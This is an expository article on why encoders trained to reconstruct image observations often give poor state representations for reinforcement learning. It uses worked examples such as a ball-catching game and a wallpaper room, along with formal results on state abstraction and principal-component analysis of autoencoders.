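# Why state representations that reconstruct observations well often fail to support policy learning in reinforcement learning

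## Encoders, decoders and policies in reinforcement learning from images

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and a number called the reward scores the result. Often the agent observes the environment only through images from a camera or screen. An image holds tens of thousands of numbers, few of which may matter for the next action, so in most designs a neural network called the encoder compresses the image into a short vector, and the agent chooses its action from that vector. One common way to train the encoder is to pair it with a second network, the decoder, which is trained to rebuild the image from the vector. But a vector that lets the decoder rebuild the image almost perfectly can still be a poor basis for choosing actions.

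### The decision problem

In a simple example game, a small ball falls from the top of a screen, either straight down or at a slant, and a paddle at the bottom has to catch it. At each time step, the agent can move the paddle one column left or right, or leave it where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise, and the round ends when the ball reaches the bottom.

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. In the ball game, the state consists of five numbers: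 the ball's two coordinates, the two components of its velocity, and the paddle's column.

The agent receives an observation, here an image, instead of those five numbers. Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *State Representation Learning for Control*, define an observation as raw sensor information and a state as a compact description that keeps what the agent needs to choose its actions. A single image shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so the problem is, strictly speaking, partially observable. The usual remedy is frame stacking, which treats the last few images as one observation. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, stacked three colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 63,504 numbers per observation. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a short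 stack cannot capture long-term dependencies. For those, designers use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses its action. Training aims at a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The best achievable version, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

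$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in every state.

Suppose the ball will land in five steps, five columns to the right of the paddle, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Moving right at every step earns the reward on the fifth move, so $Q^*$ for "right" is $0.99^4$, or about 0.96. Moving left or staying put makes the catch impossible, so both are worth 0. Mirroring the ball's path so that it lands five columns to the left changes only a few pixels but swaps the values of "left" and "right", whereas repainting the whole background leaves $Q^*$ unchanged.

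### Autoencoders

An encoder $\phi$ maps the observation to a latent, $z_t = \phi(o_t)$, also called the learned state representation. The policy then takes $z_t$ as its input in place of the image. An autoencoder is an encoder with a decoder $D$ attached, so that $\hat{o}_t = D(z_t)$ is a copy of the observation made from the latent alone. Training adjusts both networks together to lower the reconstruction loss, usually the squared error summed over pixels:

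$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_i \left(o_{t,i} - \hat{o}_{t,i}\right)^2$$

The latent must be much smaller than the image, or constrained in some other way, because otherwise the two networks could just copy the input to the output. Yarats and colleagues used a latent of 50 numbers, compressing the input more than a thousandfold. This formula weights every pixel equally and includes neither the reward nor the agent's action.

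A variational autoencoder replaces the single latent with a probability distribution $q(z|o)$, usually a Gaussian, from which it draws a sample. Its loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|o)}\left[-\log p(o|z)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\,\underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|o)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{regularisation}}$$

The reconstruction term is small when the decoder assigns high probability to the true image. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian of fixed width, this term is again the squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant. The regularisation term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It pulls $q(z|o)$ towards a fixed prior $p(z)$ and so limits how much information the latent can carry about any one image. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms and is 1 in the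 original method.

### Latent world models

An autoencoder represents a single moment, while a latent world model also predicts what follows from an action. This requires at least two more networks. A dynamics predictor takes the current latent and action and outputs the next latent, and a reward predictor outputs the reward. In the ball game, the dynamics predictor would take the latent for "ball high on the right, paddle in the middle" and the action "right", and return the latent for a slightly lower ball and a paddle one column over. Feeding each predicted latent back into the dynamics predictor produces an imagined sequence of any length, called a rollout, without generating images.

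Actual systems have a few more parts. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, includes a recurrent state $h_t$ that aggregates the history, and describes the decoder as serving learning and interpretation. Many models also predict whether the episode will continue, as *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) does. The best-known family is Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. In Murphy's simplified form, the loss of its world model is

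$$L = \sum_t \Big[-\beta_o \ln D(o_t|h_t,z_t) + \beta_z\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t|h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big)\Big]$$

with a further term for the reward predictor. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second has the same shape as the regulariser of the variational autoencoder, but the fixed prior has gone: its place belongs to the latent distribution that the model predicted before the new image arrived. Lowering this term makes the latents predictable. World models that drop the first term are decoder-free.

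### Three ways to put the parts together

The oldest arrangement trains the encoder first, freezes its weights, and then trains the policy on its latents. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, did this for a car-racing game seen from above. They recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random, trained a variational autoencoder to compress each frame into 32 numbers, and then trained a recurrent network to predict the next latent. Neither network had any information about the reward. They fit the policy last, as a linear map from the latent and the recurrent state to steering, acceleration and braking. The policy had 867 parameters, while the autoencoder had more than four million. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, just above the 900 at which the game counts as solved.

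The encoder and the policy can also learn at the same time, with reconstruction as an extra loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{rec}}$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ stands for the losses of the policy and the value function, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer must tune. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, class this use of reconstruction as an auxiliary task, an additional prediction made from the latent whose errors are also used to train the encoder. The latent must then support both rebuilding the image and predicting returns. The designer must also choose carefully which gradients reach the encoder. In the final design of Yarats and colleagues, the encoder learns from the reconstruction loss and the value function's loss, but not directly from the policy's loss.

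In the remaining arrangement, the policy learns from imagined rollouts, which are sequences generated by a world model. Ha and Schmidhuber also tried this, in a scenario of the shooting game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs. They trained the policy entirely on these rollouts, and in the real game it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the required 750. Their encoder and predictor still had separate losses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Dreamer line as merging the encoder and predictor into one jointly trained object.

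Echchahed and Castro distinguish when an encoder learns, before or during policy training, from whether the policy and value losses affect it. An encoder is decoupled if neither loss affects it, even if it keeps learning alongside the policy. Yarats and colleagues used a decoupled encoder in one experiment, where they updated a variational autoencoder after every policy update but passed no gradients between the autoencoder and the policy.

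### Why reconstruction was attractive

Reward provides little information for training a large network. In the ball game, it is zero at every step except the last, and often at the last step too. Yarats and colleagues measured the effect on simulated robot tasks by giving one learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, either images or the true positions and velocities of the robot's parts. On a walking task with a maximum score of 1,000, the agent with the true state reached 974 after 1,000 episodes and the agent with images reached 33. The gap was smaller on a task that involved spinning an object with a finger, 945 against 645. The encoder accounted for over 90% of the parameters in their agents, so most of what an image-based agent has to learn is in the encoder.

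A decoder gives the encoder far more training signal than the reward does. One colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 target values, and every image the agent receives provides a full set, whether or not the agent earns a reward. Training can therefore start on recordings of random behaviour, without any rewards. The trained model may also work for new tasks in the same environment. Oh counts this reuse among the main advantages of world models, since only the goal or the reward function has to change. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that training their autoencoder together with a reward-predicting model might have focused it on the parts of the image that mattered for the task, but made it less useful for other tasks.

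People can also check a latent by decoding it into an image. If the ball is missing from the image, the policy may have no information about the ball. This check is informal and can mislead. In the Doom experiment, the decoded frames did not show the right number of monsters, but the policy still worked.

This reasoning assumes, as Lesort and colleagues spell out, that a true state plus some noise generated the observation. If the noise is not too large, compressing the observation should preserve the important information in the state. The ball game on a plain black screen fits this assumption well, because five numbers determine every image and the shortest code for the images is some version of those numbers. The argument weakens if a film of moving leaves plays behind the ball, because a code that reconstructs the image must then describe the leaves too. Similarly, *Make the Pertinent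 Salient* says that a world model's reconstruction term is likely to help the latent retain critical information when observations contain mainly what the task requires.

### Three claims about reconstruction

Discussions of the subject often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the latent contains the information the task needs. *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2022) states this explicitly. If the ball in a game covers 4 of the screen's 7,056 pixels, a decoder can leave it out and still get more than 99.9% of the image right. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed a similar problem in their own system, where the autoencoder reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered in the racing game. Low returns alone cannot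 show that the latent lacks the necessary information, because a policy can fail for many other reasons. Testing this requires examining the latent directly, for instance with a linear probe, a linear model fitted to predict the ball's position from frozen latents. Even if the probe fails, the latent might contain the position in a form that no linear model can extract.

In that case, a policy has trouble using the information even though it is present. An encoder that returns the image unchanged is an extreme example. Its reconstruction error is zero, and its latent is sufficient for control, meaning that one could still compute an optimal policy from it. But the policy still has to learn from 63,504 inputs, with which it scored 33 on walking. Echchahed and Castro address this by defining a good representation as one that is informative enough for function approximators of limited capacity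 to learn an optimal policy. A representation with too little information rules that policy out, but excess information can also slow learning. The relevant experiments compare how fast policies learn from latents that contain similar information arranged differently.

Probes provide little evidence about the boldest claim, that reconstruction never helps. Testing it requires training the same agent with and without the reconstruction loss and comparing returns, and a single clear gain would refute it. An engineer can accept that a decoder guarantees nothing and still add one because a particular robot learns faster with it. What the decoder reconstructs also matters. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) compares agents that reconstruct the full image with agents that reconstruct only its task-relevant part, in scenes with distractors, which are visible things that affect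 neither the reward nor the right action. Reconstructing only the relevant part gave the best results of any reconstruction loss there. A poor result with full images may therefore be evidence against that target without showing that reconstruction itself is at fault.

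## What a state representation must keep for control

Training by reconstruction pushes a latent to keep everything visible in the observation, but control usually needs much less. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes a spectrum of latents, from those with enough information to rebuild the observation to those that group observations together and keep only what matters for optimal control. To judge reconstruction, we need the exact conditions a latent must meet at each point on that spectrum.

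In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) classified such groupings for problems in which the agent sees the whole state. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) extended the classification to agents that see only part of the state. Their encoder takes the history $h$, which is all observations and actions so far, and returns the latent $z = \phi(h)$. If a single observation shows the whole state, it can replace the history. A prime marks the next time step, so $o'$ is the next observation and $h'$ is the history that includes it.

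### Three kinds of latent

A Q*-preserving latent never merges two histories that differ in the optimal value of any action:

$$\phi(h_1) = \phi(h_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(h_1,a) = Q^*(h_2,a) \quad \text{for every } a$$

In the ball game, this latent can drop the colour of the background, because repainting it changes no action's value.

A self-predictive latent has to support two predictions, the expected reward and the probability of each next latent:

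$$\mathbb{E}[r\,|\,h,a] = R_z(\phi(h),a) \qquad\quad P(z'\,|\,h,a) = P_z(z'\,|\,\phi(h),a)$$

The left-hand sides use the full history and the right-hand sides use only the latent, so the equations mean that the rest of the history would not improve either prediction. Without the reward condition, an encoder that returned the same vector for every history would satisfy the remaining condition, because its next latent is perfectly predictable. This failure is called collapse. In fully observed problems, a grouping of states that meets both conditions is called a bisimulation.

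An observation-predictive latent also predicts the expected reward, but it predicts the next observation instead of the next latent. It must also be possible to update it from one step to the next:

$$P(o'\,|\,h,a) = P_o(o'\,|\,\phi(h),a) \qquad\quad \phi(h') = \psi(\phi(h),a,o')$$

The update rule $\psi$ computes the new latent from the old latent, the action and the new observation, so a latent that keeps only the information needed to predict the next observation is not enough. Suppose the ball passes behind a wide board and will reappear on the left or the right in three steps. The next image shows only the board in both cases, so a latent that merged them could still predict it. But no update rule could separate the two cases again before the ball reappeared.

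### Why each kind implies the weaker ones

Every observation-predictive latent is also self-predictive. The update rule makes the next latent a function of the current latent, the action and the next observation, and the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current latent and the action. Adding up the probabilities of all observations that lead to a given next latent gives

$$P(z'\,|\,h,a) = \sum_{o'\,:\,\psi(\phi(h),a,o') = z'} P_o(o'\,|\,\phi(h),a)$$

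The right-hand side depends on the history only through $\phi(h)$, which is the condition for predicting the next latent. Both kinds of representation already share the reward condition.

Every self-predictive latent is also Q*-preserving. The proof counts the steps left to play. Let $Q_k(h,a)$ be the best expected return over $k$ steps, starting with action $a$. With one step left, this is just the expected reward, which depends on the history only through the latent. Now suppose the same holds for $k$ steps, so that $Q_k(h,a) = q_k(\phi(h),a)$ for some function $q_k$. Then, for one step more,

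$$Q_{k+1}(h,a) = R_z(\phi(h),a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P_z(z'\,|\,\phi(h),a)\,\max_{a'} q_k(z',a')$$

and again only the latent appears on the right. With bounded rewards and $\gamma$ below 1, $Q_k$ approaches $Q^*$ as $k$ grows, so $Q^*$ too depends on the history only through the latent.

A latent can be self-predictive without predicting observations, and it can preserve Q* without being self-predictive. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) uses a grid of three columns and three rows in which entering the right-hand column earns a reward. A latent that records only the column reduces nine states to three. It predicts the reward and the next column, so it is self-predictive, but it cannot predict an image that shows the agent's row. For the second case, take $\gamma = 0.99$ and two states. In one, any action gives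 a reward of 0.99 and ends the episode. In the other, any action gives no reward, and the action after it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every action has value 0.99 in both states, so a Q*-preserving latent may merge them, but the merged latent cannot predict the next reward.

A still coarser latent keeps only the optimal action. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes this as the coarsest level in the hierarchy of Li and colleagues, with bisimulation as the finest. The optimal policy is still a function of such a latent, but standard algorithms may not find it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises earlier results showing that Q-learning, which estimates $Q^*$ from experience, converges to an optimal policy on a Q*-preserving latent but can converge to a worse one if the latent keeps only the optimal action.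 Methods that search directly over policies may still find it.

Training can produce either kind of grouping. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks with the same encoder architecture to navigate a maze from overhead images, one with DQN, which learns action values, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both solved the maze. DQN's latents were similar for positions that are equivalent by the maze's symmetry, a grouping that matches the values in this maze. PPO's latents were similar for positions with the same best action. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent by symmetry, so the two groupings differ a great deal.

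### Sufficient but not minimal

A latent is lossless if a decoder can recover the input from it exactly. Ni and colleagues prove that in a fully observed problem, a lossless latent meets all the conditions above. Such a latent is sufficient for control because the decoder can recover the full state, and anything that depends on the state, including the next observation, the reward and $Q^*$, can then be computed from it.

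A minimal latent merges every pair of states that the task allows it to merge, and a latent that reconstructs observations well is usually far from minimal. Even a Q*-preserving latent can hold more than an optimal policy needs. In a small grid world that Walsh and colleagues describe, the state includes a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. One action changes the colour but never helps, and it carries a penalty that depends on the current colour. A Q*-preserving latent must still store the colour, because the value of that bad action depends on it. It can drop the counter, which cuts the number of states from the order of $d^2$ to the order of $d$. A latent that keeps only the best action and its value can drop the colour as well, so its size does not grow with $d$, and planning with it still gives an optimal policy.

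*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) proposes a practical test of sufficiency, which checks whether a single choice stays within an allowed loss for all the states that share a latent. A latent that encodes the state losslessly passes trivially, because no two states share a latent.

Something else must therefore explain why reconstruction fails. The latent may be too small to hold everything in the observation, or the observation may lack information that only the past reveals. Even when all the information is present, it may be arranged in a way that is hard for a policy to use, or the agent may have too little data to learn which parts matter.

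### Limited capacity: the wallpaper room

An agent stands in a room with a door on the left and a door on the right. A small lamp is lit over one of them. Choosing that door earns a reward of 1, and choosing the other earns 0. The wallpaper has one of 16 patterns and does not affect the reward. All 32 combinations of lamp side and wallpaper pattern are equally likely, so it takes 1 bit to record the side and 4 bits to record the pattern.

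Suppose the image has 84 by 84 black or white pixels, each wallpaper is a random arrangement of them, and each lamp covers four pixels, white when lit and black when not. A 4-bit latent has only 16 values for 32 images, so it must merge some. When it merges two images, the decoder's best output is their average, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every pixel where they differ. Two images that differ only in the lamp differ in 8 pixels, for an error of 2. Two with different wallpapers differ in about half of the 7,056 pixels, for an error of about 880. The latent therefore minimizes error by storing the wallpaper and leaving out the side.

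| What the latent stores | Bits | Average squared error | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side and wallpaper | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Wallpaper only | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Side and three of the four wallpaper bits | 4 | about 880 | 1 |
| Side only | 1 | about 1,650 | 1 |

If the latent encodes only the wallpaper, the lamp is equally likely to be on either side for every value of the latent, so no policy can average a reward above 0.5. One bit recording the lamp's side is enough to average 1. Of the two 4-bit latents, a policy using the one with much lower reconstruction error earns half the reward. Adding a fifth bit removes the problem, so the failure comes from the capacity limit and the reconstruction loss together. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a bisimulation keeps the positions of the dishes in a room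 and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper.

The example also shows how reconstructing an observation differs from predicting the next one. Suppose the agent plays many rounds and the lamp changes at random between them. If the wallpaper stays the same, an observation-predictive latent needs all five bits, four to predict the next image and one to predict the reward. If the wallpaper also changes at random every round, the current pattern doesn't help predict the next one, so one bit is enough. In both cases, a lossless copy needs five bits and a self-predictive latent needs only one.

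### Missing history: one frame of a moving ball

The proof that a lossless latent is sufficient assumes that the observation shows the whole state, but a single frame of the ball game does not show which way the ball is moving. Suppose the ball is directly above the paddle and five steps from landing. If the ball is moving right by one column per step, the paddle must move right on every step to catch it. If the ball is moving left, the paddle must move left on every step. Both cases produce the same frame but require different actions.

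An encoder that sees only this frame gives both cases the same latent, even if its decoder reproduces every pixel. The latent is therefore not Q*-preserving. If both directions are equally likely, no policy based on it can catch the ball more than half the time from this position. A larger latent or a better decoder would not help, because the input does not contain the ball's direction.

Stacking frames supplies the ball's velocity, because two successive frames show how far and in which direction it moved. Ni and colleagues note that when a task has a fixed maximum length, stacking all past observations and actions always makes the problem fully observed, though the input grows with every step. A recurrent encoder avoids that growth by updating its latent at each step, in the form $\psi$ requires.

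A recurrent encoder can carry information forward from earlier frames, but training may not lead it to do so. If the decoder reconstructs only the latest frame, the loss does not reward storing a ball's velocity, because the frame can be drawn without it. Predicting the next frame does reward storing velocity, because the ball's next position depends on it. Reconstructing a stack of frames has a similar effect, because the reconstruction must show the ball in several successive positions.

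### Poor arrangement and too little data

A latent must not only contain the information a policy needs but also let the policy read it consistently. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) demonstrated this in image classification, without any reinforcement learning, by changing the coordinates of frozen latents reversibly, so no information was lost. When all images shared one coordinate convention, performance on new tasks was 0.4096. When the convention varied from image to image, performance fell to 0.0154, and undoing the changes restored it to 0.4096. The experiment establishes that recoverable information can be almost useless to a shared decision rule, but the changes were deliberate and extreme, so it does not establish how badly an ordinary autoencoder arranges its latents.

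Even a well-arranged lossless latent can be hard to learn from when data are limited. In the wallpaper room, an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each latent and action has 64 values to learn from the five-bit latent and only 4 from the one-bit latent. With the one-bit latent, the agent also learns something about all 16 wallpapers from each round. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a common reason for merging states when data are limited. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an earlier analysis that treats the choice of how much to merge as a trade-off between approximation error, from merging states that differ, and estimation error, from having too few samples for each group.

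Ni and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant detail on simulated robots that observed sensor readings rather than images. They added 16 to 256 random numbers to each observation. These distractors didn't change the best achievable return, but as their number grew, agents trained to predict the next observation got worse much faster than agents trained to predict the next latent. Agents with no prediction task did worse still, even though they didn't have to model the noise, so predicting a partly irrelevant target was evidently better than relying on the reward alone.

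The same paper also reports results on 20 small grid-world tasks with no added observation noise, where the agent saw only part of the grid and earned a reward only on success. Agents that predicted the next observation learned fastest on average, followed by those that predicted the next latent, and both learned faster than agents trained on reward alone. So the latent that keeps the least information is not always the quickest to learn from. When rewards are rare and observations are clean, a richer prediction target can provide useful training signal.

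### One reward function or many

A latent that keeps only what $Q^*$ needs is tied to one reward function. If the reward in the wallpaper room later depends on the pattern, a latent that stores only the side will lack the information the agent needs, while a lossless latent will still have it. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) makes the same objection to bisimulation, which may discard features that matter for control if the current reward does not depend on them.

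*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) gives an example using the three-by-three grid. In the first task, moving right is always the best action, so a latent with a single value is enough for an optimal policy. The second task moves the rewarded column and the barrier, so the agent must know its column to choose between left and right. The single-valued latent fails here, but a latent with one value per column works in both tasks because it predicts the rewards that follow any sequence of actions.

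This example most directly shows a problem with latents that keep only the best action. In the first task, moving right is worth more in the middle column than in the left one, so a Q*-preserving latent would already distinguish the two columns. Predicting rewards does not guarantee transfer to every task either. A latent that recorded only the column would fail if a later task rewarded the agent for reaching the top row. In experiments on selected Atari games, Halvagal and colleagues found that latents organised around the environment's symmetries transferred better than those organised around shared actions.

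Meng and colleagues make the dependence on future tasks exact. For a family $\mathcal{H}$ of tasks, each a function $h$ from an input to the correct output, they treat two inputs as equivalent only if every task treats them alike:

$$x \sim_{\mathcal{H}} x' \iff h(x) = h(x') \;\text{ for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

These groups form the coarsest latent that is sufficient for every task in the family. Adding a task can split groups but never merge them, and a latent that merges two inputs from different groups makes at least one task impossible to solve exactly. In the wallpaper room, one bit is enough to find the rewarded door. If half the patterns are striped, adding a task that depends on whether the wallpaper is striped raises the requirement to two bits. With enough tasks that depend on the wallpaper, the requirement reaches five bits, and only a lossless latent is sufficient. In their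 image experiments, training an encoder to keep the distinctions that expected tasks would need raised performance on new tasks by 0.17 when labelled examples were scarce. With full supervision, the gain was 0.02 and not clearly different from zero.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how much a very broad family of tasks requires. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, with a success rate at most a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible. In a finite, fully observed environment where every state can be reached from every other, the agent's choices reveal each transition probability $P$ to within

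$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an optimal agent with $n = 51$ and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1. The policy of such an agent must therefore encode an accurate model of the environment. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not encode one, and it is provably impossible to infer anything definite about the transition probabilities from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of the state, act partly at random or can pursue fewer goals.

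When an agent will face other tasks, the objection is a good reason to keep more information than the current reward requires, but a weaker reason to choose that information by pixel error. In the wallpaper room, the 4-bit latent with the lowest reconstruction error would be useful for any later task about the wallpaper, but the agent can't use it to find the rewarded door, which is its only current task.

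## What a reconstruction loss makes an encoder keep

In the wallpaper room, the 4-bit latent with the lowest reconstruction error leaves out the lamp because the lamp covers only a few pixels. The same arithmetic applies to any encoder that trains on squared pixel error and can't store everything in the image. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Dreamer and several newer world models, including some built on transformers or diffusion models, rely mainly on this loss.

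### What it costs to leave something out

Suppose the latent $z$ lacks some feature $f$ of the image, such as the ball's position. The decoder's best output at each pixel is then the average over all images that share this latent, and the remaining error is the variance around that average. If the latent also held $f$, the decoder could use a separate average for each value of $f$, and the expected error would fall by

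$$\Delta(f) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[o_i\,|\,z,f]\;\big|\;z\big)\Big]$$

With a squared-error loss, encoding a feature in $z$ reduces the loss by the pixel variance that the feature explains beyond what $z$ already explains. This reduction grows with the number of pixels the feature changes and with the square of the change in brightness. It involves neither the reward nor the action, so two objects with the same size, contrast and movement get the same weight, even if one determines every reward and the other has no effect on reward.

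Suppose the ball game is shown as a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the ball is a white square of 2 by 2 pixels on a dark background. A decoder that leaves out the ball gets four pixels wrong by about 1 each, for a squared error of about 4. Suppose the lighting also flickers, changing the brightness of the whole image with a standard deviation of 0.05. A decoder that ignores the flicker makes a small error at each of the 7,056 pixels, and the expected squared error is $7{,}056 \times 0.05^2$, or about 17.6. An encoder with room for only one of the two features gets the lower loss by storing the flicker, although no agent can play without knowing where the ball is. Even ignoring a flicker with a standard deviation of 0.024, about six steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, gives about the same error as leaving out the ball. If the ball had half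 the contrast, leaving it out would give an error of only about 1.

Standard measures of image quality hide the loss of the ball. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB), compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

A copy that is perfect except for the missing ball has a mean squared error of 4/7,056 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 32 dB, which is in the normal range for compressed photographs. A copy that shows the ball but leaves out the flicker scores 26 dB. The first copy scores higher, but nobody could play the game from it. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) makes the same point about pixel losses in general, describing the penalty for neglecting a small but important part of the state as "almost negligible".

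Ha and Schmidhuber's autoencoder failed to draw road tiles in a driving game, which may be a real case of this. They blamed the omission on training the autoencoder on its own, but they didn't measure how much pixel variance the tiles explained, so their remark illustrates the problem without testing for it. The driving agent still solved the game despite the omission.

### Linear autoencoders and principal components

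If the encoder and decoder are both linear, it is possible to say exactly what the latent keeps. Let $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the pixels. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the images along one direction in pixel space, called a principal component. With $K$ numbers in the latent, the best a linear decoder can do is to reproduce the images within a $K$-dimensional subspace and lose everything outside it. The loss is smallest when that subspace consists of the top $K$ components, and what remains is

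$$L_{\min} = \sum_{j>K} \mu_j$$

So a linear autoencoder performs principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for compressing data.

In the flickering ball game, the flicker is a single component with an eigenvalue of 17.6. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 1,764 non-overlapping positions, its 4 units of variance spread evenly over 1,763 components, each with an eigenvalue of about 0.0023. A linear autoencoder with 50 latent numbers uses one for the flicker, and the other 49 recover only about 0.11 of the ball's 4 units.

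A deep encoder can store the ball's position in two numbers, so it avoids the worst of this problem. But Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, prove that for a sufficiently powerful encoder the linear analysis remains exact if the decoder is linear, and that it describes the start of training with any decoder. Deep autoencoders should therefore learn the top components first, and in the paper's experiments they did.

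### When pixel variance and the task disagree

Balestriero and LeCun wanted to know why autoencoders that draw convincing images produce poor latents for recognising objects. Their model has a linear encoder $V$ that feeds both a classifier $W$ and a decoder $Z$. The columns of $X$ are images, the columns of $Y$ are their labels, and $\lambda$ is the weight of reconstruction:

$$L = \|W^\top V^\top X - Y\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|Z^\top V^\top X - X\|_F^2$$

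They solve this in closed form. With $\lambda$ near zero, the solution is ordinary least-squares regression on the labels, and as $\lambda$ grows it turns into principal component analysis. The two tasks are perfectly aligned if the best encoder is the same for every $\lambda$. They prove that this happens exactly when the top $K$ eigenvectors of $X^\top X$ and those of $Y^\top Y$ span the same space. For each pair of images, $X^\top X$ has an entry that measures how similar their pixels are, and $Y^\top Y$ has one that measures how similar their labels are. Alignment thus requires that the main ways the images differ in pixels are also the main ways they differ in labels.

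Real data never met this condition, so the paper also defines a degree of alignment between 0 and 1. If $U_k$ holds the top $k$ eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, then

$$\text{alignment}(k) = \frac{\|Y^\top Y\,U_k\|_F^2}{\|Y^\top Y\|_F^2}$$

which is the share of the label structure that survives in the best $k$-number code for the pixels. For images without a background, alignment was high even when $k$ was only 20% of the number of pixel values. It was lower for datasets with more classes. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it rose only in proportion to $k$, so full alignment required a latent as large as the image.

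Balestriero and LeCun call learning by reconstruction misaligned, ill-conditioned and ill-posed. To demonstrate the misalignment, they trained a classifier on filtered TinyImageNet photographs. It reached 45% test accuracy on images with only the top components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% on images with only the bottom components, which explain 20% (the two sets overlap slightly). The classifier was trained on filtered images rather than an autoencoder's latents, so the results show where the useful information lies, but not how much of it a trained autoencoder keeps.

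"Ill-conditioned" refers to the order in which components are learned. Gradient descent reduces error faster along components with larger eigenvalues, and in natural images the eigenvalues fall off steeply, so an autoencoder learns broad patches of light and dark early and fine detail very late. In the linear version of the ball game, the flicker's eigenvalue is nearly 8,000 times that of any component of the ball. Even an encoder with room for everything may therefore not encode the ball for most of its training, long after its reconstructions have begun to look good.

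Many encoders can reach the same reconstruction error, and the loss alone doesn't select among them. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of deep autoencoders on photographs from ten classes. One autoencoder in each pair was trained only to reconstruct, while the other was also trained with a classifier attached to its latent. Both reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but at a given error, the accuracy of a classifier reading the latent ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how useful a latent is. The result also counts in favour of reconstruction, because the more useful latents reconstructed the images equally well. With enough capacity, a single latent can support both reconstruction and the task, provided that another training signal favours the information the task needs.

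These experiments all concern image classification, but the algebra holds for any numerical targets $Y$, including the optimal value of each action. Perfect alignment would then require the largest pixel differences between images to match the largest differences in action values. In the ball game they don't match, because the flicker changes every pixel but no action value.

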